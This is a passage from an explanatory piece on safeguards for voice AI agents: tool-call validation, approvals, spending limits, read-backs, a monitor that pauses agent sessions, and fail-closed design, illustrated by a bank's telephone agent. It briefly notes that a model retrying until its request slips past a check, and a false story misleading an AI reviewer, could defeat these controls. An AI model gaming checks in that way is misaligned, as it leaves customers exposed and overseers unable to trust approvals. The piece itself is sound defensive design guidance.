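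1. The software confirms that the tool exists and that the call names the right parameters, which takes microseconds.
2. It consults a map of the permitted steps to see whether the tool is allowed at this stage of the conversation. This adds almost nothing.
3. It checks the form of each value, such as whether an amount falls within a permitted range. This also takes microseconds.
4. For the most consequential values, another model may check whether they match what the caller said. This can add hundreds of milliseconds.

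Uniphore uses the slow check only for values such as account identifiers, financial amounts and medical codes. When a call fails, the language model receives an error message and tries again, and after too many failures a human agent takes over. The timings come from the company, which publishes no error rates with them. Retrying is also risky, because a model that keeps changing its request until it passes may eventually produce a faulty one that the check misses.

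The background path doesn't check anything by itself, so developers have to choose where each action runs. OpenAI runs some tools, including web search and code execution, on its own servers and automatically returns the results to the background model. The developer's own software runs custom functions, so a bank should make "send money" a custom function to keep control over whether the money moves. Tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking models to other software, can also send an approval request, and OpenAI pauses the background work until the application approves or refuses.

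OpenAI warns that interrupting GPT‑Live's speech does not stop its background work. If a caller shouts "Stop!" during a transfer, GPT‑Live may fall silent at once while the transfer continues, and the caller can easily assume it was cancelled. The application has to cancel the transfer separately, check whether the cancellation succeeded, and then tell the caller. Because the transfer may already be queued, the application also has to mark the request as blocked and check for that mark immediately before it executes anything.

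The extra time is limited because, as Uberti and Malkani concede, the voice model can't hide an arbitrarily slow response. Short spoken updates help, although OpenAI cautions that badly used ones become filler and make the wait feel longer. The updates also have to be accurate. While a transfer waits for the caller's approval, the model can safely say "I'm checking that now", but "That's on its way" would be false and might lead the caller to hang up without approving it.

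### Approvals, limits, drafts and read-backs

An approval step holds a proposed action until a person or a program allows it. Using the on-screen approval button in ChatGPT Voice is slower than saying "yes", but speech is a poor way to give permission. OpenAI notes in its advice to developers that "yes" may confirm an appointment, acknowledge a question or refer to an earlier suggestion. In a full-duplex call, where both sides can speak at once, people can also say "yes" before they have heard the amount of a payment, and the voice may belong to someone else in the room.

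People who have to approve everything soon stop reading the requests. OpenAI's *Changelog* describes an alternative introduced on 30 October 2026 for some users of its Agents API, a service for building AI agents. A model approves or denies certain tool and permission requests based on the intent of the conversation and the risk. This spares users many prompts, but a false story that misleads the agent could also mislead a reviewing model that relies on the conversation.

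A spending limit reduces the number of approvals without asking a model to judge intent. Let *p* be the share of transfer requests that are fraudulent, *c* the share of those that a check catches, and *d* the cost to an honest customer of waiting for it. The check is worth its delay when the amount exceeds

(1 − *p*) × *d* / (*p* × *c*)

If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, the check catches half of the frauds, and the wait costs an honest customer the equivalent of 50 pence, the check is worthwhile above about £1,000. If it caught every fraud, the threshold would fall to about £500. The threshold has to apply to the day's total, or a thief could send £900 five times without triggering the check. Thieves may also learn the threshold and stay just below it, which would make *p* higher there and justify a lower threshold. The hard spend limits that OpenAI introduced in July don't serve this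 purpose, because they cap what a developer pays OpenAI.

When an action is hard to undo, the system can begin with a step that is easy to undo. It can save a transfer as a draft, or hold the money for five minutes before sending it. A customer who realises during those minutes that they chose the wrong recipient can cancel without needing that person's help.

A read-back repeats the details of a bank transfer before the customer confirms them. GPT‑Live is poorly suited to read-backs because, as OpenAI explains, it paraphrases the results an application gives it to say aloud. If it says "forty" when the draft transfer is for 400, the customer approves the wrong amount. The bank's software should generate the read-back directly from the draft and play it as a fixed recording or synthetic speech. If the customer then changes the amount or the recipient, the earlier confirmation no longer counts.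 OpenAI recommends the same rule for appointments.

OpenAI's *Voice agents* suggests a cascaded system for services that need many approvals. A bank could use GPT‑Live for most of a call and switch to a cascade for the transfer. The caller would notice the slower pace but probably wouldn't mind it while sending money.

### Acting before the sentence ends

All of this assumes the system waits for a complete request. On 15 October 2026, OpenAI added a feature that lets an application act while the user is still speaking. GPT‑Live can now call a service named Decisions directly, and an application can also trigger it as each fragment of the transcript arrives. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the service handles questions with a limited set of answers, such as where to route a request. It uses GPT‑6 Luna and, by OpenAI's account, answers up to ten times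 faster than the same model does through OpenAI's standard interface.

According to OpenAI, GPT‑Live reaches Decisions through "native delegation", so when it gets a decision mid-sentence, it is still sending the question to another model, though a much faster one. The application then acts on the answer, and its software can still block or delay the action.

An application that acts before the user finishes speaking may carry out the wrong request. If a user says "Send Maya four hundred, no, forty pounds" at 150 words a minute, the correction is complete 0.8 seconds after "hundred". An application that sends the money as soon as it has a name and a number will send £400 instead of £40. OpenAI warns that later speech can change a request and advises developers to keep their usual permission and confirmation checks before consequential actions. Looking up Maya's account details early is harmless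 by comparison, because the application can discard them.

Decisions could also make checks faster. A single request can contain up to 400 questions, so a bank might ask at once whether the caller is reporting a theft, whether they have changed the amount, and whether they seem confused in the transcript. OpenAI gives the speed of Decisions as a ratio, so a developer would have to measure the delay in seconds before relying on it during a call.

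Voice control of a computer raises a related concern because a single click can delete a file or send a message. When OpenAI launched GPT‑Live in July, it considered the voice models' own cybersecurity risk highly constrained, partly because they couldn't run code and had broad access to tools only through other models. It promised to reassess its safeguards before enabling more tools. Voice control reached ChatGPT's desktop app within a month of the launch.

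When outside developers use computer control, the background model proposes an operation, and the developer's application carries it out after any approval check and returns the result. The application can therefore block an operation before it happens. People using ChatGPT's own desktop app have less assurance of such a check, because OpenAI's rule about on-screen approval refers to the web and phones and may not apply on the desktop.

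Clicks are hard to check one at a time because clicking "OK" may be trivial or disastrous, depending on the window. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor that follows the whole sequence of an AI agent's actions. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if it was a false alarm.

### A bank's telephone agent

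A British bank connects GPT‑Live to its telephone line and gives the background model functions to look up a balance, freeze a card and send a transfer. The times below are illustrative.

| | Reading out a balance | Freezing a card | Sending a transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast the harm is | About two seconds of speech | A thief can spend within minutes, and a wrong freeze blocks the next payment | Often seconds after the money leaves |
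| Can the bank undo it? | No | Yes, but not the effects of a missed payment | Often not |
| Which check applies | Identity, before the lookup | Which card it is, with identity checked afterwards | Identity, limit, read-back, approval in the bank's app, fraud screening |
| How long it may take | Up to 30 seconds | One second | About half a minute, or days if the bank suspects fraud |
| What the caller hears meanwhile | "Please confirm in the app and I'll look it up" | "I'm freezing it now" | "It's ready, but it hasn't gone yet" |
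| If the checker fails | No balance by phone | The bank freezes the card anyway | The transfer stays unsent |

The bank protects a balance as it would a PIN, by keeping it from the voice model. Its software holds back the lookup until the customer has confirmed their identity in the app, so neither model receives the balance before then. After that, it should pass on only the balance the customer asked for. If it passes on the whole account record, GPT‑Live might mention a salary or a clinic's name later in the call, when someone else is listening.

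The bank treats the freeze the opposite way, because delay helps the thief. It could use Decisions to start the freeze as soon as the caller says "My card's been stolen". Sometimes the caller will continue "twice this year, so do you sell insurance?", and the bank will have to lift the freeze. Lifting it requires a full identity check, since a thief would want it lifted too. The software should also limit how many cards one caller can freeze and send an alert to the customer's registered phone for each freeze. The assistant says "It's frozen" only after the card system confirms it.

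For the transfer to Maya, the bank combines most of the earlier checks:

1. The background model drafts a transfer of £40. Software checks the recipient and the limit in microseconds.
2. Another model compares the draft with the conversation, including the correction from 400 to 40. This takes about 0.6 seconds.
3. The software plays a 20-word read-back taken from the draft, which lasts eight seconds.
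4. The customer approves the transfer in the app, which takes perhaps 15 seconds. Fraud screening runs during the read-back and the approval.
5. The software confirms that nothing in the draft has changed since the approval, and sends the money once.

The whole process takes about 24 seconds. Except during the read-back, the customer can keep talking to the assistant, for example to ask when the gas bill is due. Small transfers to saved recipients could skip the app and take less than ten seconds.

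All but one of these checks can pass even when the customer is being defrauded. In a "safe account" fraud, the customer's identity is genuine, the read-back is accurate, and the customer presses the button willingly because a criminal has told them that their savings are at risk. Only the fraud screening could catch this, from signs such as a new recipient and an unusually large sum. The bank then needs more than 24 seconds. Since October 2024, British rules have let banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud, which gives a person plenty of time to call the customer back.

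Based on the three functions, the bank should act first and check afterwards when it can undo an action and waiting would do harm. It should hold any action it can't undo until the check is finished, however quickly the conversation moves.

### When the checker is slow or fails

A system *fails closed* if it blocks everything when a safeguard stops working, and *fails open* if it lets everything through. OpenAI advises developers to make actions that need approval fail closed, so that they stay blocked if a check fails or times out.

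A system can fail open without anyone choosing that behavior. LiteLLM is software that routes applications' requests to different AI models and can apply safety filters on the way. According to LiteLLM's *Realtime API Guardrails*, if a developer selects a filter that doesn't support live sessions, the software logs an error but still starts, and runs those sessions without the filter. A developer who never reads the log would think the filter was working. A bank can guard against this by sending its system a forbidden test request every few minutes and raising an alarm if the request gets through.

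Failing closed stops legitimate transfers too. A fraud checker that works 99.9 percent of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, during which nobody can send money by phone. In that time, the assistant should offer the app or a call back rather than keep the customer waiting with repeated promises. An attacker could also overload the checker on purpose. If the bank fails closed, this only stops transfers, but if it fails open, the attacker could steal money.

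Freezing a card is the exception, because refusing to freeze a stolen card when the bank's identity service is down helps only the thief. The bank therefore has to set the failure behaviour separately for each function.

A slow checker can approve a request after the customer has changed it. Suppose the customer asks to send £400, the check stalls, and the customer changes the amount to £40. If the approval for £400 then arrives, the application must not apply it to the £40 request or restore the £400 one. OpenAI recommends giving each changed request a new version number so that the application can recognise results for earlier versions.

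The payment system may also fail to respond after the bank has sent the money, and trying again could pay Maya twice. The software should look up the original payment before retrying, and the assistant should tell the customer that the outcome is unconfirmed. Two connections to the same call can also cause a duplicate payment if both receive the instruction to pay, so OpenAI advises developers to make only one of them responsible for each action. It also recommends testing cases such as slow and failed checks, false alarms, alerts that arrive while a tool is running, and late results from cancelled work.

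### A freeze that does lasting harm

The rule fails when the bank can undo the action but not its consequences. Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner one evening. He calls her bank from their shared landline, gives her name and date of birth, and reports her card stolen. The assistant freezes it within a second, as the bank intended. An hour later, she can't pay for a hotel room. The bank can lift the freeze the next morning, but by then she may have gone back to him.

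A slower check would have protected her, but it would also give real thieves more time to spend. The bank could reduce the harm by letting her lift the freeze in the app, though that doesn't work if he has taken her phone. It could also leave a small allowance for travel and a night's lodging, though thieves could spend that money too. The bank can't choose between these remedies by looking only at the freeze function, because the harm from a mistaken freeze depends on where the customer is and how else she can pay.
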